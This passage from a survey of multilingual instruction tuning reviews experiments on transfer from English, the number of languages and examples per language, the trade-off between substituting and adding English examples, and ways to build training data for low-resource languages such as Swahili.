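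*Lens* (2024), a method for improving a model's weaker languages, supports a similar conclusion. It brings the representations of different languages closer together and strengthens what is specific to each language. *Lens* reports that the language-specific part contributed more to the improvement, and suggests that current models already share much of their knowledge across languages after pretraining.

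*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (Weber, Thellmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the main counterexample. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data was only about 42% English, and tested it in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. It did clearly better with about 64,000 examples per language than with about 1,000, which they take as evidence that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not hold in general. However, part of the difference came from the type of data. ChatGPT wrote the responses in the large set, and a random sample of about 1,000 of them also beat the translated LIMA examples. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, did well with about 1,000 examples. Weber and colleagues didn't train it on the large set because of the cost, so it is unclear how much more it would have gained.

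### Whether English examples alone are enough

The two founding experiments differ on whether a model tuned only on English already answers in the user's language. Shaham and colleagues examined 240 responses from models that were each tuned on one language and prompted in another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. Only about 20 of the 240 would have come from the model tuned on English, but they saw the same behaviour when they read more of the output. Kew and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B needed examples in a second language to answer reliably in the user's language.

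Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, found that Llama 2 can learn to do it from English alone, under certain conditions. They tuned it on English examples and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. People scored the language of each response as 0 (wrong), 1 (right, with occasional switching) or 2 (right throughout). The table compares the results of the three groups:

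| Experiment | Model | English examples | Answers in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 4,640 | Almost always |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 13B | 15,000 | Usually (1.87 out of 2) |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 7B | 15,000 | Somewhat less often (1.71) |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | Often not (1.27) |
| Kew and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 3,200 | Not reliably |

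The amount of data seems to explain part of the disagreement. A model trained repeatedly on a small English set can overfit and learn to write English whatever the request. Chirkova and Nikoulina got similar results with 1,000 examples sampled from their larger set, so the smaller set's content was not the cause. Kew and colleagues trained for the equivalent of about 40 passes through their 3,200 examples (if each training sequence held one conversation), which could also have caused overfitting.

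The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, also matters. When Chirkova and Nikoulina trained all the parameters, a rate of 0.00001 worked. At ten times that rate the model lapsed into English, and at a tenth of it some answers were irrelevant. Their companion paper, *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (2024), reports that with the right rate, older types of model also nearly always wrote in the correct language.

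Neither explanation accounts for PaLM 2, which had a small tuning set and many passes but almost never switched languages. Shaham and colleagues attribute this to its multilingual pretraining. Chirkova and Nikoulina's results give that idea some support. After English-only tuning, a version of Llama 2 7B with further pretraining on ten languages scored 1.89 for language, compared with 1.71 for the original.

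If PaLM 2 was already answering in the right language, the 40 examples must have improved something else. The judge picked the better response without giving reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the gain was in content, fluency or style. In the Llama 2 experiments, much of the gain may come from answering in the right language more often. When the model answers an Italian prompt in Italian instead of English, the response no longer gets an automatic grade of 1, even if its content is no better.

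Chirkova and Nikoulina avoided this problem by leaving responses in the wrong language out of their other scores. When they added machine translations of the training data, Llama 2 13B's language score rose from 1.87 to 1.96. Fluency barely changed, factual accuracy fell from 1.46 to 1.24, and helpfulness fell from 1.35 to 1.09. The drops are uncertain because people rated responses to only 30 requests per language, and poor translations may have contributed. But the multilingual examples did not appear to improve anything except the choice of language. Most of the evidence for a broader improvement in quality therefore comes from PaLM 2.

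English-only tuning also left a quality gap that language agreement doesn't measure. Llama 2 13B scored 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 in the other three languages. For example, it explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up when answering in the other languages.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a more recent study of Greek, shows that a model can learn the wrong rule about which language to use. It examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Given 1,000 questions in Greek, the base models never reasoned mainly in Greek. After tuning in one direction only, the model reasoned in a language other than English for all 1,000 test questions, even when explicitly told to reason in English. After tuning on pairs in which the reasoning matched the language of the question, it reasoned in Greek for 98% of the Greek questions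 and in English for all of the English ones. Besides protecting the model's English, English examples are therefore useful because without them the model may learn to always use the new language instead of matching the user's.

### A mix for $1,000

Suppose a developer wants a model pretrained mostly on English to answer in Swahili, and has 4,000 English examples and $1,000 to pay native speakers. If a speaker earns $25 an hour and takes 15 minutes to correct each machine-translated example, the budget pays for 40 hours of work, or 160 corrected examples.

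The developer should first check that the base model can write Swahili at all. They can test this cheaply by putting a few sample exchanges in Swahili at the start of a prompt, as Ponce and Etchegoyhen did in other languages, and having a native speaker read the output. If it is mostly nonsense, 160 examples are unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on pretraining text or a different model.

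If the output is reasonable, the developer can divide the 160 examples among Swahili and three other languages:

| Language | Examples | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3,840 | 96% |
| Swahili | 40 | 1% |
| Three other languages | 40 each | 1% each |

Kew and colleagues gained more from adding languages than from adding examples in the same languages, and PaLM 2's scores rose until the fourth language. Using all 160 examples for Swahili would be simpler, though, and neither experiment tested this exact choice for a low-resource language, so a developer who has the resources for a second training run should try both. The Slavic results give little reason to choose languages related to Swahili. Languages that the base model writes well are a sensible choice because errors are then easier to find.

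The developer picks 160 English examples at random, assigns each to one language, and translates both the instruction and the response. Each translation replaces its English original, so the total stays at 4,000. Some examples don't translate well. Weber and colleagues marked 66 of LIMA's 1,030 examples as potential problems, including code and references specific to English-speaking cultures. At that rate, about 10 of the 160 would need extra attention or a substitute.

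Kew and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps of 64 examples, which would be 32 passes through this mix, with an average of 2.6 non-English examples per step. They used LoRA, which trains small sets of added parameters instead of the whole model, and each run took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. Chirkova and Nikoulina's results suggest trying three learning rates and comparing language agreement in the target languages. The developer should do the same with the original 4,000 English examples, because a well-chosen learning rate might be enough to get answers in Swahili without any new data. The six runs would take about 48 hours.

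### What the experiments left out

The original experiments included few truly low-resource languages. Shaham and colleagues chose their languages, including Swahili, from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The method failed on the languages that were rarest for Llama 2, but two of these, Greek and Hindi, have far more text on the web than most of the world's languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina tested only high-resource languages and expected transfer to be harder for others.

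Most of the test requests were translations too. Kew and colleagues found that their translations were usually decent but sometimes too literal. For example, "bullet points" became a word-for-word Hindi phrase that a native speaker would probably not use. So the results may overstate how well the models handle requests that people write in their own language, about their own surroundings.

Replacing English examples also makes any drop in English scores hard to explain. Dhaliwal and colleagues point out that the drop could come from the model's limited capacity or from the missing English data.

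The base models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers now often train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) notes that neither founding experiment tested whether the effect of a small mix persists after this stage. Work on newer reasoning models has used far more data. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), the multilingual tuning set started from 45,000 mathematics solutions, divided among six languages.

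Neither founding experiment measured whether the models refused harmful requests. Chirkova and Nikoulina scored harmlessness, and nearly every response received full marks, but the requests were ordinary, such as asking for a recipe. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used 200 unsafe requests. In English, base models with a few sample exchanges in the prompt were almost as safe as the instruction-tuned versions (4.88 versus 4.96 out of 5). In Spanish, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B with the samples fell by 1.24 points, even though the samples were in Spanish and the models almost always answered in the right language.

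## Choosing how many languages and how much data

In PaLM 2, English scores fell as other languages took a larger share of the tuning mix, but in several later experiments they rose. These results seem to disagree partly because researchers make a mix multilingual in two ways. Substitution replaces English examples with examples in other languages and keeps the total fixed, while augmentation keeps all the English examples and adds examples in other languages.

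### One budget, two designs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English examples and can obtain Swahili translations of any of them. Training makes three passes through the data, with 64 examples per step:

| Mix | English | Swahili | Total | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 469 |
| Substitution | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 469 |
| Partial augmentation | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 563 |
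| Full augmentation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 938 |

Under substitution, English performance could drop because English examples were removed or because the model's capacity is limited. Augmentation rules out the first explanation, but full augmentation trains the model on every task in two languages and for twice as many steps. If its English improves, the extra training might account for the whole gain.

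Substitution suits a developer with limited training time. A developer who already has the English examples but is short of Swahili ones gains little by discarding any of the English. Shaham and colleagues used substitution for their 40-example result, while most of the larger studies since have used augmentation.

### Up to ten languages

Dhaliwal and colleagues tested augmentation in 220 training runs. For each of two tasks, they made 22 tuning mixes of one to ten languages and trained five base models on every mix. The models were Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion. One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions per language. The other was API calling, in which the model reads a conversation and writes a command for another program, such as a calculator. It had about 3,000 examples per language. A command counted as correct only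 if its name and every value matched exactly. All the languages in a mix had translations of the same examples, so larger mixes contained no new problems.

The simplest comparison is between English alone and English plus Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili:

| Language of the test | Comparisons in which the two-language mix won | Median gain in API calling | Median gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
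| English | 75% of 40 | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| The added language | 87.5% of 40 | 9.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Languages not added | 74.4% of 160 | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |

The gains outside the added language were small. The 1.6-point gain in mathematics is four more problems solved out of 250. The win rates are also less certain than they would be with 240 independent comparisons. The comparisons all use the same ten English-only runs, one for each model and task, so a single English-only run that happened to go badly could produce 24 wins. The published 95% confidence interval for English, 60% to 86%, treats the comparisons as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

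As the mixes grew to ten languages, accuracy mostly kept improving in low-resource languages but levelled off in high-resource ones. On API calling, however, the smallest model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3, improved until the mix had four or five languages, then got slightly worse. Its accuracy in mathematics did not decline this way, nor did the larger Qwen-3 models' accuracy on API calling.

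Low-resource languages also gained more than high-resource ones from being included in the tuning data. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared a model tuned on English and the test language with a model tuned on nine languages that did not include it. In the largest model of each family, the nine-language mix always did at least as well as the two-language mix for Spanish and Japanese. For Bengali and Swahili, it matched the two-language mix in 62.5% of cases and never beat it, even though it contained 4.5 times as many examples.

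To summarise all the runs, Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a run contributes to accuracy when the others stay the same. Two of its terms concern the mix:

$$\text{accuracy} = \ldots + 0.089\,I + 0.053\sqrt{\frac{L}{10}}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the test language is in the mix and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the number of languages. The remaining terms cover the model's size and family, the task, and whether the model was tuned. Going from one language to ten raises the last term by $0.053 \times (1 - 0.316) = 0.036$, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. Going from one language to two adds 0.7 points. Including the test language adds 8.9 points, so a developer who wants a model to perform well in Swahili gains far more from adding Swahili examples than from adding nine other languages. The regression cannot show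 that returns diminish with each added language, because the square root already builds that pattern into the formula.

### More languages or more training?

In these experiments, the total amount of data grew with the number of languages. Training used up to six passes through the data, with 512 examples per step. For mathematics, that is at most about 117 steps with English alone and 1,170 with ten languages. For API calling, it is at most about 35 steps with English alone and 350 with ten languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues intended six passes to be enough for every model to stop improving, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. Still, a model trained for only 35 steps might improve with more training in English. They did not include an English-only run with as many steps as the multilingual one, and they leave comparisons with a fixed budget to future work.

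The objection weakens some results more than others. In the same runs, with the same amount of training, the added language gained 8 or 9 points, while languages not added gained 2 or 3. Extra training cannot explain that difference, so the benefit of including a language is fairly secure. The small gains in English and in unseen languages could come from either the added language or the extra training.

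Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, extended the same design to 52 languages. They tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, first on English alone, then on English and Chinese, then with the other languages added one at a time in alphabetical order, for 52 versions in all. Each language added about 65,000 examples. On two of three multiple-choice tests of common sense, average accuracy rose with the number of languages, but with diminishing gains. The third test showed little trend. Accuracy in English and Chinese did not clearly improve with more languages, and on the third test it was highest for both when the model was tuned only on English.

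Accuracy dropped sharply on all three tests in the run that added Korean. Every later mix also contained Korean, yet this run was an outlier, so Korean was probably not the cause. Ji and Chen trained each mix only once, so an unlucky run can look like the effect of a language.

Languages outside the tuning mixes gained little when the mixes included more languages. Tuning improved results for Basque and Haitian Creole, which were in BLOOM's pretraining data but not in any mix, but adding more languages did not improve them further. Quechua was in neither the pretraining data nor the mixes, and its accuracy stayed close to the base model's. On one test, Swahili accuracy correlated more strongly with the mix's total family similarity to Swahili (0.96) than with the number of languages (0.56). The total counts Swahili itself when it is in the mix, so the correlation may mostly reflect the benefit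 of including Swahili.

### How many examples per language

In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) kept the languages fixed and varied the amount of data. They started with 10,000 English examples and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Their main models were the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere.

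The amount of data needed depended on the task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, scores for open-ended requests and summaries levelled off at about 400 examples per language. Mathematics scores peaked at about 13 times as many, although the gains slowed after 400. The larger model did almost as well with English data alone as with multilingual data, and any gains from the multilingual data came from the first 200 to 400 examples per language.

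Small gains on open-ended requests may partly reflect variation between runs. GPT-4o graded the 7-billion model's responses from 1 to 5, and the average over eight languages rose from 3.64 with English only to 3.88 with 400 examples per added language. In two other sets of runs, the same model with the same amount of English data averaged 3.71 and 3.74. Perhaps half to two thirds of the gain is therefore real, and differences of a few hundredths between mixes are too small to be meaningful.

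Shimabucoro and colleagues also report that unseen languages (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese) still scored below the four added ones, which they take as a possible limit of cross-lingual transfer. But the gap already existed after English-only tuning, when the training data included none of the seven languages. With 400 examples per added language, the 7-billion-parameter model's grades rose by 0.29 in the added languages and 0.27 in the unseen ones, so transfer seems to have worked almost as well as direct inclusion. None of the seven languages is as low-resource as Swahili, which may be why inclusion mattered so much less than it did for Dhaliwal and colleagues.

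The script of the added languages made some difference. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on English, Chinese and Japanese improved its responses in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but training it on English, Spanish and French did not reliably improve them. In mathematics, the model scored 37.4% with the Spanish and French mix and 36.6% with the Chinese and Japanese mix, a difference too small to support a preference.

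Combining tasks caused more problems than combining languages. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all three tasks together, its best mathematics score was 8% lower than after training on mathematics alone. The 35-billion-parameter model matched its earlier best of 68% with fewer mathematics examples. A small model may need fewer tasks as well as fewer languages.

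### Holding the total fixed

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, machine-translated 52,000 English examples into eight languages. They compared tuning on the English set, on all 468,000 examples, and on a random sample of 52,000 drawn from all nine languages. Training on the sample took the same amount of compute as training on the English set but gave much better results across languages. Training on all the examples gave slightly better results still in the nine languages they covered.

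Much of the advantage over English-only models came from answering in the right language. Chen and colleagues scored any response in the wrong language as zero, which lowered the English-only models' scores by far the most. These models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very poorly in Bulgarian, Russian and, in most cases, Chinese.

In Bengali and Norwegian, which were in none of the mixes, BLOOM models tuned on the small sample did better than those tuned on the full data. Chen and colleagues conclude that long training on a fixed set of languages can make a model worse at others. If so, augmentation could do harm that a test in only the training languages would miss. The evidence is limited, with 50 requests per language and one family of models.

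The results also depended on the training method. With LoRA, multilingual tuning was at least as good as tuning a separate model for each language in almost every case. When Chen and colleagues instead trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the separate models were generally better.

Weber and colleagues tuned models on a set of examples in one language, on translations of the whole set into five European languages, and on a mix the same size as the original set, with a fifth of the examples in each language. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the full translations, with five times the data, improved the average score across languages. The same-size mix improved it for two of the three datasets and reduced it for the third. In every case, the same-size mix without English did worse than tuning on one language. The larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, usually benefited from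 both the full translations and the same-size mix.

The largest gain was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, for the model tuned on five languages over the one tuned on Italian alone. This was the best of many comparisons, each scored once, so a typical gain is smaller. Human judges also preferred the five-language model to one tuned only on German, in 62.8% of 242 German responses. In both comparisons, the five-language model had five times as much data.

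The same-size comparisons suggest that replacing some English examples with examples in other languages usually improves performance in those languages. The extra examples in an augmented mix improve performance further, by an amount that varies with the model and the data.

### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers worry about adding languages partly because of the curse of multilinguality, an effect in pretraining. When a model of fixed size trains on more languages, its predictions in each language can get worse because the languages compete for the same parameters.

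Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in a language, and fitted this formula:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens in each language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The middle term is the loss from too small a model, and the last term is the loss from too little text.

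The exponent $\phi$ was positive (0.11), so adding languages slightly increases the loss due to limited model size, which is the curse of multilinguality. The exponent $\psi$ was negative (−0.04), so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present, which is cross-lingual transfer.

The formula gives how much the model and its training text must grow to add languages without making any of them worse. Four times as many languages require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, so each language needs only $2.74 / 4 = 68.5\%$ as much text as before. Computation grows roughly with the product of model size and text, so it rises by a factor of $1.4 \times 2.74 = 3.84$. Training four separate one-language models would take four times as much computation as training one, so sharing a model saves only about 4% of the computation. The saving in text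 matters more for a language that has little of it.

These figures assume equal amounts of text in every language and ignore repetition. A developer who gives Swahili as much weight as English has to repeat the Swahili text many times. Longpre and colleagues found that this repetition brought diminishing returns in Swahili and Hindi.

They also measured which languages help each other, by training models on two languages at a time or estimating the result from related measurements. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less. Script seemed to matter little in the PaLM 2 tuning experiments, possibly because pretraining has to teach spelling and vocabulary and tuning mostly doesn't. Often, one language helped another but was not helped by it.

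The curse describes how well models predict text after pretraining on billions of tokens, so it doesn't imply that adding 10,000 instructions in another language will weaken a model's English. Dhaliwal and colleagues found little sign of such an effect with up to ten languages in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Their smallest model did decline, which is consistent with limited capacity, but only on one of two tasks.

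### Reinforcement learning in other languages

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, studied a later stage of training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, software scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. They trained nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on logic and mathematics problems, using a separate run for each of 11 languages and another for a mix of all 11. Every run had 500 steps of 64 problems, so the mix was a substitution design, with about 2,900 problems per language instead of the 32,000 in a single-language run.

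The table gives the average improvement on new problems of the same types, in percentage points, when the models received an additional reward for reasoning in English:

| Language of the training problems | Gain in English | Gain in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 20.7 |

A large part of the improvement carried over between languages, but English was often not the best source. For Swahili, English was the weakest of the ten other languages. Training on Swahili raised scores in other languages by about 18 to 21 points, less than training on most languages did. The mix of 11 languages included some Swahili but improved Swahili scores no more than training on Telugu alone did. For this type of training, a small share of Swahili in the mix was a poor substitute for training entirely in Swahili.

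Some runs also damaged the models' existing abilities. After training, Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy on easy mathematics, but its accuracy on hard mathematics fell by an average of 14.1 points in the training language and 18.1 in other languages. Training on English problems mostly prevented this drop, while training on a mix of languages was less effective. Training assistant versions of Qwen3 on Swahili or Telugu also caused severe losses on unfamiliar tasks that contained English text. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once and did not use the common penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a different recipe might avoid some of this damage. A developer who tested only easy problems or only the training language would not have noticed it.

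### Teaching a task in English

A model might do badly at Tamil mathematics because it is weak in Tamil or because it has not learned the task. Du and colleagues separated these causes in models that choose among given options, such as whether a passage answers a question. They tuned Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, on 24,000 examples. In some runs the mix included English examples of four tasks, and in others it had none for those tasks. No run had Tamil examples of them. The table gives accuracy in Tamil, averaged over three runs:

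| Task | No examples of the task | English examples of the task | The same, with 2,000 Tamil examples of other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 70.7% | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant (retrieval) | 93.7% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Recognising toxic text | 52.7% | 50.2% | 53.8% |

Training on English examples taught the model to do mathematics and choose tools in Tamil, but made it much worse at retrieval in Tamil. Accuracy on English retrieval changed by less than 3 points, so testing only in English would not have revealed the problem. Du and colleagues did not establish the cause. Adding Tamil examples of other tasks recovered at most a small part of the loss. English examples did not help the model recognise toxic text in either language, so improvement in mathematics does not imply improvement on safety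 tasks.

In another experiment, they replaced some of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones. Without any Tamil, Qwen3.8 was 19.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The gap narrowed to 13.9 points with 2,000 Tamil examples and to 11.9 with 8,000, so most of the improvement came from the first 2,000. Swahili followed the same pattern with smaller changes, from 11.9 points to 9.2 and then 8.7.

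Without any Tamil training examples, Google's Gemma 4 was only 4.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and adding them made no reliable difference. Choosing Gemma 4 over Qwen3.8 would therefore have improved Tamil accuracy more than 8,000 Tamil examples did. These tests didn't require the models to write in Tamil, so the best choice for a chatbot could be different.

### A decision procedure

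The experiments cover different tasks and few low-resource languages, so the numbers below are starting points for a developer's own tests.

1. Compare several base models in the target language before collecting data. A model that starts far behind may stay behind.
2. Keep the English examples and add others. Replace English only if training time is the limit, and keep a substantial share of it even then.
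3. Include the target language if it is low-resource. Transfer from other languages is a reasonable substitute only for languages with plenty of pretraining text.
4. Choose the number of languages and examples from the size of the model:

| Model size | Target language with plenty of text | Low-resource target language |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion parameters | English, the target and at most two others, with about 400 examples each | English and the target first, then test whether a third language helps |
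| 1 to 8 billion | Several languages, with about 400 examples each for open-ended requests and up to 5,000 for mathematics | The same, with the largest share of new examples in the target |
| About 30 billion | English alone as a first test, then 200 to 400 examples | About 2,000 examples in the target, and more only if the gap is still large |

5. If the budget pays for only a few hundred new examples, spend most of it on open-ended requests in the target language. Cover mathematics and other specialised tasks with English examples, which are cheaper. With a larger budget, machine translation can supply thousands more if native speakers find its quality acceptable.
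6. Test every important task in the target language before and after training, including tasks that were not in the mix and difficult problems. Du and colleagues tested how well models classify harmful and toxic content, but none of these experiments measured whether a chat assistant refuses harmful requests, so refusals need tests of their own.

The developer with 10,000 English examples and 2,000 Swahili translations could compare three runs of 563 steps each: English only, substitution and partial augmentation. Equal training time removes the main doubt about the published augmentation results. If both multilingual runs beat English alone in Swahili, the Swahili examples explain the gain. If only substitution lowers the English score, the missing English examples are the likely cause. If both lower it by a similar amount, limited model capacity is probably the cause. If the results are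 close, the developer would need to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

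## Obtaining training examples in languages with little data

A developer who needs 2,000 instruction-response pairs in Swahili has four main ways to get them. They can machine-translate English pairs, ask native speakers to write new ones, generate instructions to match existing Swahili texts, or have a stronger model write both the instructions and the responses.

| Source | Cost per example | Coverage | Typical faults |
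|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Well under a cent | Languages with a usable translator | Literal phrasing, damaged code, English-centred subjects |
| Native speakers | About $6, at 15 minutes each and $25 an hour | Languages with enough willing writers | Uneven quantity, habits of a few writers |
| Reverse instructions | Probably under a cent | Languages with web text and a usable translator | Web clutter, instructions that don't fit the text |
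| A stronger model | Well under a cent | Languages that the stronger model writes well | That model's errors and style |

### Machine translation

The developer translates each English instruction and response with a translation program or a general language model. A general model may carry out an instruction instead of translating it, for example by writing a poem when given "Write a poem about rain". To prevent this, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, put special tags around each prompt before translating it.

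Some parts of an example have to stay in English when it is translated. Suppose the right response to a request is the command `set_alarm(time="07:00", label="Wake up")`. The alarm program recognises only the names `set_alarm`, `time` and `label`, so the translator can change "Wake up" but nothing else. In their API-calling data, Dhaliwal and colleagues kept command and parameter names in English and translated the conversation and, where appropriate, the values. Software then checked that each command still had a valid format, and native speakers inspected a sample.

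Translation programs trained mainly on single sentences often struggle with text that contains code. For this reason, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, translated their instructions into Basque with a language model they had trained further on Basque text. Salamanca and colleagues had the same problem with test prompts, where translated programming questions got much lower automatic quality scores than the other prompts. They used one model to separate the text from the code and another to retranslate the text, then put the code back unchanged. A few tasks become useless when translated, such as correcting English grammar, because the translator removes the mistakes.

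Even accurate translations tend to have simplified vocabulary and unidiomatic word order, a style that linguists call translationese. A model trained on them can learn to write that way. Translated examples also keep the topics of the English originals. Salamanca and colleagues therefore had language models rewrite some translated prompts to sound more natural, refer to local people and places, or ask for something harder.

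A well-aligned model may refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid most of these refusals by translating templates with the harmful words removed.

### Writing by native speakers

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest project of this kind. Over a year, Cohere's non-profit research lab recruited 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries, who wrote new prompt-response pairs, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. The resulting dataset contains 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote about 139,000 of the pairs from scratch. Most of the rest are improved versions of other volunteers' pairs, and about 22,000 are edited examples from older or machine-translated datasets.

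Many pairs cover subjects that a dataset translated from English would probably miss. One Igbo instruction, for example, is about how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival. If each pair took 15 minutes at $25 an hour, the whole dataset would have cost about $1.3 million.

The number of pairs in each language depended on who volunteered. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people contributed all the pairs, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor. A model tuned on the Zulu pairs therefore learns one writer's style and interests. One person's misunderstanding of the task can also affect thousands of examples. A contributor to English, Somali and Arabic submitted 3,684 pairs, and in at least some of them the "instruction" was an extract from a text and the "response" was its continuation. Such pairs teach a model to continue text, which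 a base model already does.

Singh and colleagues encouraged better work by publishing a quality score for each volunteer, based on other volunteers' ratings. They also asked volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences, and editing made responses 25% longer on average. Longer prompt-response pairs got somewhat better ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.27), so length is a poor substitute for review.

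### Reverse instructions

Reverse instructions start from a text that someone wrote in the target language. The text becomes the response, and a machine produces only the instruction. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, applied the method to almost 200 languages. One of their examples is in Persian:

1. They drew a text at random from Wikipedia or a cleaned collection of web pages. This one was an article about heterotopia, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for places that are in some way "other".
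2. A translation model turned the article into English.
3. A language model read the English version and wrote an instruction that it could answer: "Explain the concept of heterotopia as described by Michel Foucault."
4. The translation model put the instruction into Persian, and language identification software checked the result.
5. Other software removed hateful content, near-duplicates, and instructions containing "summarize" or "translate", which often referred to a text that wasn't there.

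The finished pair consists of the Persian instruction and the original Persian article. Its one small flaw is that the article uses the Greek-derived word for heterotopia, while the instruction uses a Persian coinage meaning roughly "other-city".

The dataset includes about 1.7 million of the 2.6 million sampled texts. Native speakers of 13 languages each rated 30 pairs. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.0 for how well the response matched the instruction and 4.4 for the correctness of the response. The main fault in the responses was clutter from web pages, such as headers and footers. Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, had the worst-formed instructions. Of these, 53% were not phrased as a question or request, and the translator mixed in standard German. Most of the other languages have plenty of text and good translators, so the averages probably overstate the quality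 for low-resource languages.

A developer can also skip the fourth step. *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs responses in Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages, which avoids machine-translated Luxembourgish. These pairs contain no instructions in Luxembourgish, so the model needs other examples to learn to answer in the user's language.

### Responses from a stronger model

If a stronger model already writes the language well, it can produce both instructions and responses. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni et al., 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as the teacher for 54 low-resource languages. The teacher wrote requests based on lists of topics, everyday situations and real web texts, then answered them. It also translated up to 15,000 English conversations per language. For each language, producing 34,000 to 50,000 examples and training a small IBM model on them cost less than $50.

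Devine and colleagues discarded a translation if it had fewer than 75% as many tokens as the original, or more than 25 times as many. The upper limit is loose to allow for scripts that the tokenizer handles badly. Most translations that repeated a phrase endlessly failed a separate format check.

They also compared the sources in 14 languages, with an average of 6.5 million tokens from each:

| Training data | Reading comprehension | Classification | Translation into the language |
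|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 66.5% | 20.0 |
| Translated examples | 41.6% | 62.2% | 18.3 |
| Generated examples | 42.8% | 66.7% | 18.8 |
| All the data (23 to 77 million tokens) | 48.8% | 74.9% | 30.7 |

Generated examples beat translated ones on these three tests and two others. But at this size neither kind clearly improved the original model, while the full dataset did, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its source. These tests don't measure how well a model answers open-ended requests, for which a few hundred examples per language were enough in earlier experiments.

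A teacher model can't supply reliable training examples in a language it barely knows. For 40 of the 54 languages, Devine and colleagues required at least 50,000 documents in a large web collection, because they expected GPT-OSS to be unreliable in languages with fewer.

### From large collections to recent models

The first large multilingual collections reused datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. A template can turn a film review labelled "positive" into the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" and the response "Positive". xP3, released in 2022, contains 81 million such examples in 46 languages. Researchers fine-tuned two multilingual base models, BLOOM and Google's mT5, on xP3 to produce BLOOMZ and mT0. Templates produce many examples with little effort, but many of the responses are only a word or two long, so they are poor training data for a chatbot.

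Two collections from 2023 relied on translation. Okapi translated machine-written English instructions and responses into 26 languages and tuned a separate model for each. Bactrian-X translated only the instructions and had an OpenAI model write the responses in the target language, to keep them from reading like translations.

Aya 101 (2024) combined these approaches in one model for 101 languages. Its training mix included templated examples, the Aya Dataset and translated data. According to Köksal and colleagues, translated datasets made up 47.5% of the mix, and translated conversations with a commercial model another 22.5%. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that the volunteers' Wolof examples went unused because Wolof was not among the 101 languages.

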